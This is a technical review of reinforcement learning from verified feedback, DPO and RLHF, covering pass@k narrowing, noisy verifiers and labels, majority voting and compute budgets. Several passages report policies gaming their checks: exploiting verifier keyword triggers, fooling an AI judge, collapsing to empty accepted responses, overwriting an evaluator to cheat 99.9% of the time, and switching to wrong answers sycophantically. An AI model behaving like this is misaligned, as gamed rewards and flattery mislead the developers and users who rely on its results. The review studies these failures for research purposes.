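Suppose a pretrained model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 26% to 48%, but average pass@256 falls from over 99% to 61%, because the trained model solves the second problem so rarely that 256 attempts usually all fail.

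Yue and colleagues found that models trained with verified feedback beat their base models when each had one attempt at a problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. This held across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. The base models also assigned reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions. Six training algorithms produced similar results, whereas training a model to imitate a stronger one extended the range of problems it could solve. They conclude that training with verified feedback mostly makes it easier to sample solutions the base model could already produce.

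Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept the pattern but dispute the conclusion. They followed individual problems while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but a larger number stopped being solvable, so the total number of solvable problems fell.

They blame updates on problems the policy can already solve. One success in eight suggests a success rate of around 12%, at which pass@256 is already almost 100%. Further updates can't raise it, but they keep concentrating probability on a few favoured solutions. When the team updated only on groups with no successes, pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. Ordinary GRPO gets no signal from such groups, so these runs used a reward of −1 for each wrong response without subtracting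 the group mean, which makes the sampled mistakes less likely. The team's full method gives most weight to prompts that the policy rarely solves, and less weight to correct responses than to wrong ones:

| Model | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 64.5 | 96.2 | 7.4 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 77.5 | 93.0 | 10.8 | 46.7 |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 75.6 | 96.6 | 9.9 | 63.3 |

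The 10-point gain on AIME 2025 is only three problems out of 30. Failing a problem 256 times also doesn't prove that the model couldn't solve it. A model with a 0.2% success rate fails that many times in a row about 60% of the time, so some of the "new" solutions may be ones the model could already produce, but rarely.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two views. A long solution succeeds only if every step does, so small improvements multiply. If a model gets each of 50 independent steps right 80% of the time, it completes the chain about once in 70,000 attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds about once in 13. Training has only made the model more reliable at steps it could already take, yet repeated sampling now routinely solves a problem that was practically unsolvable. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether a new combination of old steps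 counts as a new ability.

Some of the evidence for improvement is also weaker than it looks. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. The model had probably seen the test in pretraining, because when given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for more than half of the problems. Other model families gained little from random rewards or got worse. Chen and colleagues add that part of the usual gain comes from learning to put the answer where the checker can read it. These problems mostly affect pass@1 on older benchmarks, and they don't explain why pass@256 falls.

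The loss of rarely solved problems matters most when a developer can generate many attempts and pick out a correct one, as with code that has tests. For a user who sees a single answer, higher pass@1 may be worth the loss. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting the average score alongside the problems that the base model solved but the trained model no longer solves. The training method it proposes gained most of its advantage from keeping such problems solvable, not from solving new ones.

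*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes the hardest prompts usable by adding small hints from a teacher to problems near the limit of what the policy can solve. Groups in which every answer would have failed then contain some successes, which GRPO can reinforce. The trained policy solved problems that the base model didn't solve even with many samples (large k). Part of that gain comes from the teacher, because the hints carry information that the verifier doesn't have.

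## When extra compute makes up for unreliable labels

DPO needs more labels when some are flipped at random. GRPO with a verifier mostly needs more training steps when the verifier makes random errors, so a developer can often make up for those errors with compute. This works only if the verifier accepts correct responses more often than wrong ones and the policy can't learn to cause the errors.

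### How random errors slow learning

Rad and colleagues derive the effect for a single prompt. Suppose the policy answers it wrongly with probability p, and the verifier accepts a share a of correct responses and a share b of wrong ones, so that J = a − b. The mean reward is

μ = a(1 − p) + bp = a − Jp

and the standard deviation is σ = √( μ(1 − μ) ). Subtracting the mean and dividing by σ gives the average advantage of each kind of response:

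correct: (a − μ) / σ = Jp / σ

wrong: (b − μ) / σ = −J(1 − p) / σ

The gap between the two is J/σ. If J is positive, training makes correct responses more likely. At J = 0 the average update is zero, and below 0 training makes wrong responses more likely. With learning rate η, the probability of a wrong response changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

A verifier that accepts 10% of wrong responses has a J of 0.7 if it rejects 20% of correct ones and 0.5 if it rejects 40%. Late in training, when nearly every response is correct, σ depends only on the false rejection rate and is 0.40 with 20% false rejections and 0.49 with 40%. The error rate after t steps is then about σ/(ηJt), so the number of steps needed to reach a given error rate is proportional to σ/J. This ratio is 0.57 with 20% false rejections and 0.98 with 40%, so training with the less accurate verifier takes about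 1.7 times as many steps.

Earlier in training, when the policy is right half the time, the less accurate verifier slows learning by a factor of only 1.3. Rad and colleagues also give a simpler rule, in which the number of steps grows as 1/J. This rule leaves out σ, so it would give a factor of 1.4 throughout training.

Noisy rewards slow training most over the last few points of accuracy. Cutting a small error rate to a tenth takes about ten times as many total steps if the verifier rejects some correct responses, but only about three times as many if it never does. Without false rejections, the reward standard deviation σ shrinks along with the error rate, which gives the few remaining mistakes large negative advantages. False rejections keep σ high, so those mistakes get smaller negative advantages.

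A KL penalty changes the outcome as well as the speed of training, because the policy settles where the reward and the penalty balance. Suppose the reference model is wrong half the time, and with the penalty, a policy trained with a perfect verifier settles at a 7% error rate. By the same equations, it would settle at 14% with J = 0.7 and at 18% with J = 0.5. More training steps would not close the gap from the perfect verifier, though a weaker penalty would narrow it.

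### Tests with random errors

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 Python problems, without a KL penalty. They randomly changed the test results to produce different values of J. The model solved 12.8% of held-out problems before training, and the table shows the average of five runs after 1,410 updates:

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Held-out accuracy |
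|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning matched the theory, but every noisy run finished below the clean one. The team did not train longer to see whether the runs with positive J would catch up, so the experiment shows that models can still learn despite random errors, but not that extra steps fully make up for them.

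When J was 0.3, false acceptances did more harm than false rejections. The formula predicts this when the policy is usually wrong. At a success rate of 13%, J/σ is about 1.6 with only false rejections and 0.7 with only false acceptances. Above a success rate of 50%, J/σ is lower with only false rejections, so false acceptances should slow learning more on hard problems and false rejections more on easy ones.

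Some models tolerate much more noise. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO on 57,000 mathematics problems. They flipped the rewards for all responses to a randomly chosen share of the questions. With 40% of questions flipped (J = 0.2), accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without flips. With 50% flipped (J = 0), training failed. Accuracy started at about 5%, and some of the rise probably came from learning to put answers where the checker could read them, which takes little accurate feedback.

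The same noise can make a different model collapse, as Gupta and Joshi report for Llama 3.1 8B in these experiments with labels flipped on 30% of questions. J was still 0.4, so the theory predicts slower learning, not collapse. Lv and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama's weaker reasoning before training.

The effect of errors also depends on whether they affect whole groups or single responses. Lv and colleagues argue that flipping single responses only slows training, but a programming experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite found otherwise. Flipping the rewards of up to 15% of whole groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, while flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. One possible reason is that individual flips create false reward differences in groups that should provide no training signal. If all eight responses to a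 prompt are wrong, a 10% flip rate gives at least one of them a reward 57% of the time.

Performance can drop much more when the compute budget is fixed. In other experiments that Gupta and Joshi review, randomly flipping labels lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those runs used a fixed number of passes through the data and a KL penalty, but no clipping. Restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test, so the training settings explain part of the drop.

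### Errors that the policy can learn to cause

More training does not fix an exploitable error, and it often makes the result worse. Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic errors on their arithmetic task, where they could always check the true answer. A systematic error depends on some feature of the response, such as its format. Each run had 500 steps with four responses to each of 64 problems:

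| Verifier | Qwen3 1.7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response with a keyword common in good solutions | 64.3% | 54.3% |
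| Accepts any response with a keyword tied to imitation code | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic false rejections did little lasting harm, because the policy learned to avoid the rejected format. In a more extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and its arithmetic then improved after a delay.

When the verifier systematically accepted wrong answers, training plateaued or collapsed. The verifier that tolerated near misses was accepting nearly every response by about step 50. All the rewards in a group were then equal, so the policy stopped learning. Even the plateau scores overstate what training achieved, because the untrained Qwen model already scored 53.3% when the team sampled its answers with less randomness.

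J does not predict the collapse. The verifiers in the last two rows accept every correct answer, so J can't fall below zero, yet one of them reduced accuracy to almost zero. The theory assumes that all wrong responses are equally likely to pass, but here a wrong response with the keyword gets the same reward as a correct one. Rad and colleagues show that when GRPO rewards several kinds of correct response equally, it favours the kind that was most common at the start. The same tendency could favour a common kind of wrong response.

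Egashira and colleagues tested this more closely with 51 short phrases, each used as the trigger in a separate run. They measured how often each phrase appeared before training and the average advantage that a perfect verifier would give the responses containing it. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Frequency before training | True advantage of responses with the phrase | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
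| 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases that went with good reasoning led to plateaus, while those that went with bad reasoning caused collapse if they were common and faded out if they were rare. Before training, a developer can estimate how common a phrase is and how closely it goes with good or bad reasoning, but only for phrases they already suspect are triggers.

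The initial error rate is a poor substitute for this information. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer started with fewer false acceptances than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse results, especially for OLMo. The one-sided reward probably taught the policy to overestimate or underestimate.

Occasional accurate checks can help. With the true checker at one step in ten, runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing collapse took the true checker at every second step. The policy usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. It also helped to make the error less consistent. When the harmful keyword earned a false reward only 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't fully collapse, and at 50% it was close to normal.

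Collapse also occurs without a planted error. Gupta and Joshi cite ten runs that differed only in their random seed, all on mathematics problems with an AI judge. Five collapsed, mostly by settling within about 170 steps on empty responses that the judge accepted. But some systematic errors never become exploitable. In another study they cite, weak programming tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but changed held-out accuracy by only 0.2, and false acceptances did not become more common over 800 steps.

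### Wrong labels that match the policy's own mistakes

If an answer key lists a wrong answer and the policy sometimes gives it, GRPO reinforces that answer and penalises the correct one. If the policy never gives it, every response is marked wrong and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, compared the two cases using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 800 mathematics problems. They replaced some of the answers either with text the policy was unlikely to produce or with wrong answers it had just given. The model averaged 24.8 on six mathematics benchmarks before training, and these were its averages afterwards:

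| Labels replaced | With answers the policy doesn't give | With the policy's own wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

The policy's own mistakes did more damage at every noise level, though only slightly more from 30% to 70%. The difference was larger on tests of science and general knowledge. With half the labels replaced, the average on those tests was 57.2 when the replacements were answers the policy doesn't give and 49.1 when they were its own mistakes.

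Training on more problems helped even when half of the labels were still wrong. Increasing the dataset from 800 to 4,000 problems raised the average mathematics score from 36.1 to 40.5 when the wrong labels were answers the policy doesn't give, and from 35.5 to 37.8 when they were the policy's own mistakes.

The team also repaired labels during training by replacing a label with the policy's most common answer if that answer was becoming more frequent and had stayed the same over time. This adds almost no compute, because training generates the responses anyway. When half the labels had been replaced by the policy's own mistakes, the repairs raised the mathematics average from 35.5 to 41.9. When 90% had been replaced, the average rose only from 21.7 to 25.1, about where the model had started. The policy therefore has to learn enough from the clean labels to start producing correct answers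 to the mislabelled problems.

Tolerance for wrong labels again depends on the model and the subject. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced labels with each model's most frequent wrong answer before training. Qwen models kept improving on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong. Llama models did worse on those subjects once half the labels were wrong, as did Qwen models on less familiar graph problems. Llama's training reward on mathematics was almost the same with clean and corrupted labels, which suggests it was memorising answers.

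Some earlier evidence that training tolerates wrong labels came from faulty data. Researchers had reported that training on entirely wrong answers lowered performance by only about 5% compared with clean labels. A blog post by the investment firm Bridgewater (2026) attributes this to correct answers left in the supposedly wrong data, and puts the true drop at over 9%. Gupta and Joshi report that in the same research the average drop grew steadily, from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 with 100%. Yang and colleagues found a much sharper drop with 90% wrong labels, perhaps because they kept updating the wrong labels to match the policy's current mistakes.

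### Rewards that the policy generates itself

Majority voting, which rewards the policy's most frequent answer, can produce the same kind of error. When that answer is wrong, the label repeats the policy's own mistake. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, this happened on 26% of MATH-500 problems and 73% of AIME 2024 problems. Generating more responses per prompt does not help, because a larger sample only identifies the most frequent answer more reliably.

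Yang and colleagues compared majority voting with training on labels that were half wrong. The mathematics average was 36.9 with voting, compared with 35.5 and 36.1 with the two kinds of wrong label. Voting used no labels, so it may be a reasonable choice when the available labels are this poor. With three other self-generated rewards, based on how confident or predictable the policy's outputs were, the averages were 17.3 to 20.6, below the untrained model's 24.8.

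Longer training usually made these rewards less useful. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, majority voting helped only Qwen models with extra mathematics pretraining. A general-purpose 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved on science at first, then collapsed after 500 steps as its answers converged. Rewarding the policy's confidence led to collapse in every setting.

An average score can hide the loss of problems a model used to solve. Gupta and Joshi cite an analysis in which three models trained with majority voting stopped solving 21.6% of problems and began solving only 0.7%, while pass@1 stayed level or rose. An outside check removes much of the risk. When another team required a Lean proof of the majority answer before rewarding it, average scores nearly matched those from training with the correct answers (35.4 versus 35.6 for one model).

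### Why random rewards sometimes help

In the MATH-500 experiment mentioned earlier, random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. This is surprising because a reward that ignores the response has J = 0, so training on it should not improve the model. Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations.

The paper that reported the result attributes it to clipping, which can favour responses that were already likely. The usual upper limit is a 20% increase, which a token with a probability of 0.9 can't reach, but the lower limit stops its fall at 0.72. Random rewards can therefore make likely tokens even more likely on average. This improves accuracy if the model's most common way of solving problems is also one of its best, which may have been true of its reasoning in code.

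*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues instead that the model had memorized the test problems. It could complete many of them from partial text, while Llama 3.1 8B could complete only 3.8%. The gains from random rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025, which is newer than the model. On a benchmark built to avoid contamination, only correct rewards gave stable improvements.

A third group of researchers attributes the gains from random rewards to the strength of the model. They calculate that the effect of clipping is too small to explain these gains, which they also found in models outside the Qwen family. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) similarly concludes that random rewards work when the model is already well suited to the task, whether or not it has seen the test. In its experiments, random rewards improved both Qwen and Llama on two kinds of logic problem that suited them, but did not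 improve Llama on mathematics or either model on harder logic problems.

Lv and colleagues found related evidence that a policy can improve without learning which answers are correct. They rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for using any of 40 phrases common in careful reasoning and did not check its answers. Accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 70.2%, close to the 75.9% reached by rewarding correct answers. Accuracy then fell because the policy kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space for the answer.

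These explanations can all be partly true, and the experiments differ too much in their models, prompts and clipping to separate them. Contamination best explains why the gains were large on MATH-500 and small on AIME 2025, but it doesn't easily explain Llama's gains on logic problems. Correct labels added only 7.7 of the 29.1 points in the original experiment, so a developer needs to compare against a run with random rewards to know how much the labels contribute.

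If the outcome depends this much on the starting model, compute may help more before reinforcement learning than during it. Rahman and colleagues tested this on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that learned little when 70% of its labels were wrong. Pretraining it on another 52 billion tokens of mathematics and then fine-tuning it on worked reasoning let it improve with the same proportion of wrong labels, but neither step was enough alone. They recommend this kind of preparation over longer reinforcement learning once the training reward has levelled off and test scores have stopped rising.

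The extra pretraining, at 6N operations per token, takes as much compute as running GRPO on about 31 million responses of 1,000 tokens. It therefore makes more sense for a model that a developer will train on many tasks than as a way to make up for one poor dataset.

### A better annotator or more steps

Extra compute can also go into checking each response more carefully. In the earlier example, GRPO with eight responses takes 80NT operations per prompt, excluding the verifier. If the errors are random, the policy needs 1.7 times as many steps late in training with J = 0.5 as with J = 0.7, equivalent to about 137NT per prompt. A developer could therefore use up to 57NT per prompt to raise J to 0.7 before the checking took more compute than it saved. That is enough for a verifier about 3.6 times the policy's size to read all eight responses once.

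When the policy is right half the time, the slowdown is only 1.3 times and the break-even size falls to about 1.7 times the policy's. Both figures assume that the less accurate verifier uses no compute, which is nearly true of a rule-based checker. A model that writes out its reasoning before each verdict would have to be smaller to break even.

If a weak verifier causes training to plateau, more training steps cannot make up for its weakness. Gupta and Joshi cite programming experiments in which the policy's best reward was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter verifier and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one. Progress with the smaller verifier levelled off, so longer training would probably not have closed the gap.

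The benefit of a better annotator also levels off. Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on open-ended requests with reward models that predicted human preferences with 65%, 75% or 85% accuracy. They then used GPT-4o to compare the resulting policies' responses. The policy trained with the 85% model had a win rate only 4 percentage points above its loss rate against the policy trained with the 75% model, but it was much better than the one trained with the 65% model.

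For judges that mark answers right or wrong, the threshold can be higher. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than it started, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Accuracy can be misleading because it depends on what share of responses are correct. If only 20% are, a judge that rejects everything is 80% accurate but has J = 0.

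A small verifier can be enough if it targets the main source of errors. In one study, a 1.5-billion-parameter model rechecked only the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, which improved results by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each step only 6% longer. In another study, replacing the rules entirely with a much more accurate model added just 0.8 points.

A more accurate verifier can be the worse choice if the policy can exploit it. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned AI judge was more accurate than a rule-based checker on fixed answers, but the policy learned to exploit it. Gupta and Joshi report that the judge's reward stopped tracking true accuracy at around step 450. In one set of experiments, training the judge on known attacks prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge, though new attacks still worked 9% to 31% of the time.

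Repairing the checks can take very little compute. Rajan's automated process fixed 9 of the 11 programming tasks whose tests a model had gamed, for a total of $3.60. Unlike a larger verifier, a repaired test suite needs little or no extra compute at each later step.

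## Choosing and combining methods under a budget

The right method depends on what can judge the responses, what mistakes that judge makes, and whether labels or compute will run out first. The table compares the four methods in their usual forms. Its compute figures come from the earlier operation counts, where N is the number of parameters in the policy, M is the number in the AI annotator, and T is the number of tokens in a response.

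| | PPO-RLHF | Offline DPO | Online DPO with AI feedback | Verified feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | People, through a reward model | Usually people, before training | A language model | An answer key, tests or a proof checker |
| When to trust the labels | People usually pick the better response, and the reward model still predicts their choices on new responses | Most labels are right for every kind of pair, and the dataset includes good responses | The annotator judges the policy's current responses accurately, in either order | Responses that pass are the ones the developer wants |
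| Typical error | High scores for responses unlike those people compared | Flipped labels | Accepting wrong answers, or favouring a position or style | Answer keys reject correct answers; tests accept wrong programs |
| Cost of another label | Human time for a comparison, 2NT for a reward model score | Human time | 8MT for a pair judged in both orders | Almost nothing once the key or tests exist |
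| Compute per update, for each prompt | 20NT with one pass, 56NT with four | 16NT | 20NT plus the annotator | 80NT for eight responses, plus the check |
| Sign of failure | The reward rises while people's ratings fall | The policy ranks stored pairs well, but its own responses get worse | The win rate rises with the annotator but not with people | The reward rises while accuracy on a stricter check falls |

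### Five questions in order

1. Does a check exist for what the developer wants? If so, start with verified feedback, because it can label every new response for almost nothing. If the check covers only part of the task, use it for that part and ask the remaining questions about the rest.
2. Is the annotator accurate on the policy's current outputs? To find out, have someone reliable label a few hundred recent responses. With 200 responses, an estimated error rate of 20% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The answer can change, so repeat the test during training.
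3. Can the policy exploit the annotator's errors? Look for features that the wrongly accepted responses share. If the errors look random, more labels or training steps can often make up for them. If the policy can learn to cause them, repair the annotator or plan to stop early.
4. Does the dataset cover good responses? This matters most for offline DPO. If coverage is poor, sample new pairs from the policy before paying for more labels on the old ones.
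5. What is scarce, labels or compute? If labels are scarce, train a reward model on them and let it score fresh responses. If compute is scarce, use offline DPO on a good existing dataset.

The budget comes last because extra compute can make an exploitable error worse.

### When each label or response is expensive

Some labels take a lot of compute even when no person is involved. In protein research, for example, a single simulation can take days of GPU time. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (Kalisz, Simons and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to use a limited number of such labels with Boltz-2, a model that predicts protein structures. The study used a protein whose structure is known and scored each prediction from 0 to 1 by its similarity to that structure, as a quick stand-in for a slow test.

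Offline DPO used all its scores on one batch of predictions, while online DPO divided them among several rounds, each with new predictions from the updated model. The two methods did about equally well with 100 scores, but online DPO was clearly ahead by 500. With 1,000, its predictions averaged 0.71, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every budget. An online run with 1,000 scores took 1.5 hours, compared with 22 hours for offline DPO, which trained to convergence on its fixed dataset. Part of the difference in quality may come from the reference model, which online DPO replaced with the current policy in every round.

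Neither online nor offline DPO was the best use of a small budget. Taking the top tenth of the untrained model's predictions gave an average of about 0.60, better than offline DPO, and searching over the model's random inputs reached about 0.81. A developer who needs only a few good outputs may therefore do better to search or select than to train. Training makes more sense when the model will produce many more outputs, because those need no further scores. The comparison of online and offline DPO covers only one protein and a model that isn't a language model, so the budget at which online DPO starts to outperform offline DPO could be very different elsewhere.

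For agents that search the web, generating a response can cost more than labelling it. *OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 50 steps of GRPO on an 8-billion-parameter research agent cost about $350 in search fees, with each step taking 20 to 30 minutes. The team instead trained its own agent offline, with supervised fine-tuning on 33,000 recorded searches and then DPO on 21,000 pairs. DPO raised the agent's score on a Chinese web-search benchmark from 24.2 to 26.6. A 32-billion-parameter agent trained partly online scored 25.5, while an 8-billion-parameter agent trained online scored 31.8. These agents also differ in their training data, so the scores don't isolate the effect of training offline. The paper lists its own search fees as zero, but recording the searches also required live web access.

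### Summaries, mathematics and code

No automatic check can recognise a good summary of a post, but people and strong language models can compare two summaries fairly easily. Online DPO is a good choice when a strong annotator is available, and slow generation matters less than usual because summaries are short. A developer who has only human comparisons can train a reward model on them and use it to rank new summaries, which worked better than offline DPO in experiments by Swamy and colleagues. Offline DPO is still reasonable when compute is very limited or the only available annotator is weak. Whichever method they choose, developers should compare summaries of similar length.

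Competition mathematics usually has answer keys, so GRPO with an answer checker is the natural choice. The checker's mistakes will mostly be rejections of correct answers, which tend only to slow learning. Most of the compute goes to generating responses, so removing problems the policy can't learn from helps. Chang and colleagues dropped prompts that the policy already solved and, in most stages, those it never solved. A developer who wants valid proofs, not just right answers, needs a proof checker or a judge of the reasoning.

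Repairing code with incomplete tests is harder because the tests accept some wrong repairs. The first step is to audit the tests. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 16 sampled programs per task were enough to predict where weak tests would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the problem. New tests also need to be checked against a known correct repair, since most of the model-written tests in Rajan's audit rejected the correct repair.

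The policy must not be able to change the tests either. In another study in the same review, a small model that could overwrite its evaluator ended up cheating 99.9% of the time and solving 1.2% of the problems. In a test of tool-using agents, better protection cut successful exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing how often the agents completed their tasks.

Weak tests don't always harm the policy. In the earlier experiment, they inflated the reward but barely changed true accuracy. Developers can therefore start training before the tests are perfect, as long as they keep some tests hidden. If the pass rate rises on the training tests but not on the hidden ones, developers should stop training and repair the tests.

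### Research plans that only experts can judge

Research plans can't be checked against a known correct answer, and an expert may need half an hour to assess one. An AI judge can score every plan, but the policy may learn to exploit it. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) combines expert feedback with an AI judge. The policy trains against the judge until an expert's scores for the policy's outputs start to fall. The expert then assesses new outputs, the developer uses that feedback to improve the judge, and training continues.

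In one experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 1,000-word plans for the first experiment in an AI alignment project, with the same model as the cheap judge. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, stood in for the human expert. Training directly on the expert's scores, with roughly 100,000 assessments, raised the average score by 18 points. Ye and Benton counted that gain as 100% and measured how much of it the cheaper methods recovered. They ran a second experiment in which an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote short stories:

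| Use of expert feedback | Research plans | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding when to stop | 39% | 8% |
| Rewriting the judge's grading instructions | 35%, with 30 times fewer assessments | 35%, with 50 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning the judge | 100%, with 10 times fewer | 80% with up to 20 times fewer, 100% with 3 times fewer |

For research plans, rewriting the judges' instructions worked no better than stopping training at the right time. Fine-tuning the judges worked much better and made them robust enough to update on a fixed schedule, without monitoring for overoptimisation. The lighter schedule for research plans used 3,000 assessments initially, then 1,500 more every 250 steps.

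The expert's written comments mattered more than the scores. In the story experiment, a judge trained on comments alone did as well as one trained on both comments and scores. When the judge was trained only on scores, overoptimisation began within 200 steps in every round. A developer who is paying an expert to read a response should therefore ask for an explanation too. Choosing which outputs to send to the expert helped less. When the team rewrote the instructions, sending outputs on which the judge was inconsistent or wrong worked no better than sending random ones.

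These savings may still leave too much work for people. Cutting 100,000 assessments tenfold leaves about 10,000, or 5,000 hours of work at half an hour each. Deciding when to stop needs only occasional batches of assessments, so it may be the realistic option for a small team of experts. Human experts may also disagree with each other more than a single model disagrees with itself. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, so the difference between 35% and 39% isn't meaningful.

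### Adding a few outside checks to self-generated labels

When a developer has many problems but few answers, the policy can label the rest by majority vote, at the risk of reinforcing its own mistakes. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, tested whether correct answers for 20% of the training problems could prevent this. They trained three Qwen3 models and averaged their accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks:

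| Labels | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| Correct answers for a random 20%, votes for the rest | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| Correct answers for a targeted 20%, votes for some of the rest | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| Correct answers for all | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Obtaining correct answers for randomly selected problems gave no clear benefit over voting alone. CARE instead targets problems where the vote would mislead the policy most. Suppose five of eight responses share a wrong answer and the other three are correct. Voting then gives every response the negative of its correct GRPO advantage. In CARE, one small classifier predicts whether the vote is right, and another predicts how much harm a wrong vote would do. CARE then obtains correct answers for the most harmful cases, keeps the votes that look reliable and discards the other problems.

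Much of the benefit comes from discarding problems. The simpler selection methods, including random choice, did better when the policy trained only on the 20% of problems with correct answers than when it also trained on votes for the other 80%. A developer with a modest set of reliable answers should therefore try training on those alone before adding votes.

A proof checker can replace the purchased answers. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to try to prove the most common answer in each group. Responses with that answer get a reward if the proof succeeds and a small penalty if it fails. After a failed proof, the remaining responses get rewards that favour the more common answers among them. This method nearly matched training on correct answers. Replacing the proof with an AI judge lowered the average score across nine benchmarks by 1.0 to 2.3 points. The judge accepted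 96% of correct answers, compared with 88% for the proof checker, but 24% of the answers it accepted were wrong, compared with 16% for the proof checker.

One control run casts doubt on differences this small. It rewarded the most common answer even when the proof failed, which is equivalent to majority voting under the paper's formula. Yet for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this run averaged 34.2, while the majority-voting run averaged 41.4. Unless the two set-ups differed in some unreported way, chance variation between runs can be larger than the differences between methods.

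Even an inaccurate verifier can help if it only adjusts how much each answer's vote counts. Gupta and Joshi cite a tool-based verifier that was right about only 25% to 39% of the answers it accepted. Using it to weight the votes beat plain majority voting for all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but using it to discard answers made the results worse.

Whether training needs outside checks depends on whether the policy makes the same errors across many prompts. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that voting can replace verification when errors are specific to individual prompts, because they largely cancel out across a batch. But errors that many prompts share, such as a common misconception, add up. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) finds that collapse occurs only when training uses many problems, and attributes this to the parameters the problems share.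 Adding problems can therefore dilute separate errors but amplify a shared one. During collapse, the policy's self-assigned reward approaches its maximum while accuracy falls, often until the policy gives the same answer to every problem. Detecting this requires at least a few problems with known answers.

### How open recipes order the stages

Open training recipes usually combine several methods, but the order varies. The Olmo 3 reasoning models go through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then verified training. Ettinger and colleagues found that verified training helped more after DPO than directly after fine-tuning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter version used about 200,000 preference pairs for DPO and 105,000 prompts for verified training, which had no KL penalty.

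The 32-billion-parameter version shows what each stage contributed. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition, and IFEval tests instructions that a program can check:

| After this stage | AIME 2025 | IFEval | AlpacaEval (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 66.2 | 83.9 | 69.1 |
| DPO | 70.7 | 80.6 | 78.6 |
| Verified training, 750 steps | 72.5 | 89.0 | 74.2 |
| Verified training, 2,300 steps | 78.1 | 93.8 | 69.1 |

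The long verified run improved mathematics and instruction following but erased all the chat improvement from DPO. The 7-billion-parameter model's chat score rose slightly during verified training, so this trade-off isn't inevitable.

Problems from the DPO stage can also survive verified training. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested how the general-use, 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model responded when a user insisted that its correct answers were wrong. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after fine-tuning and 32% after DPO, and the rate stayed about the same after verified training.

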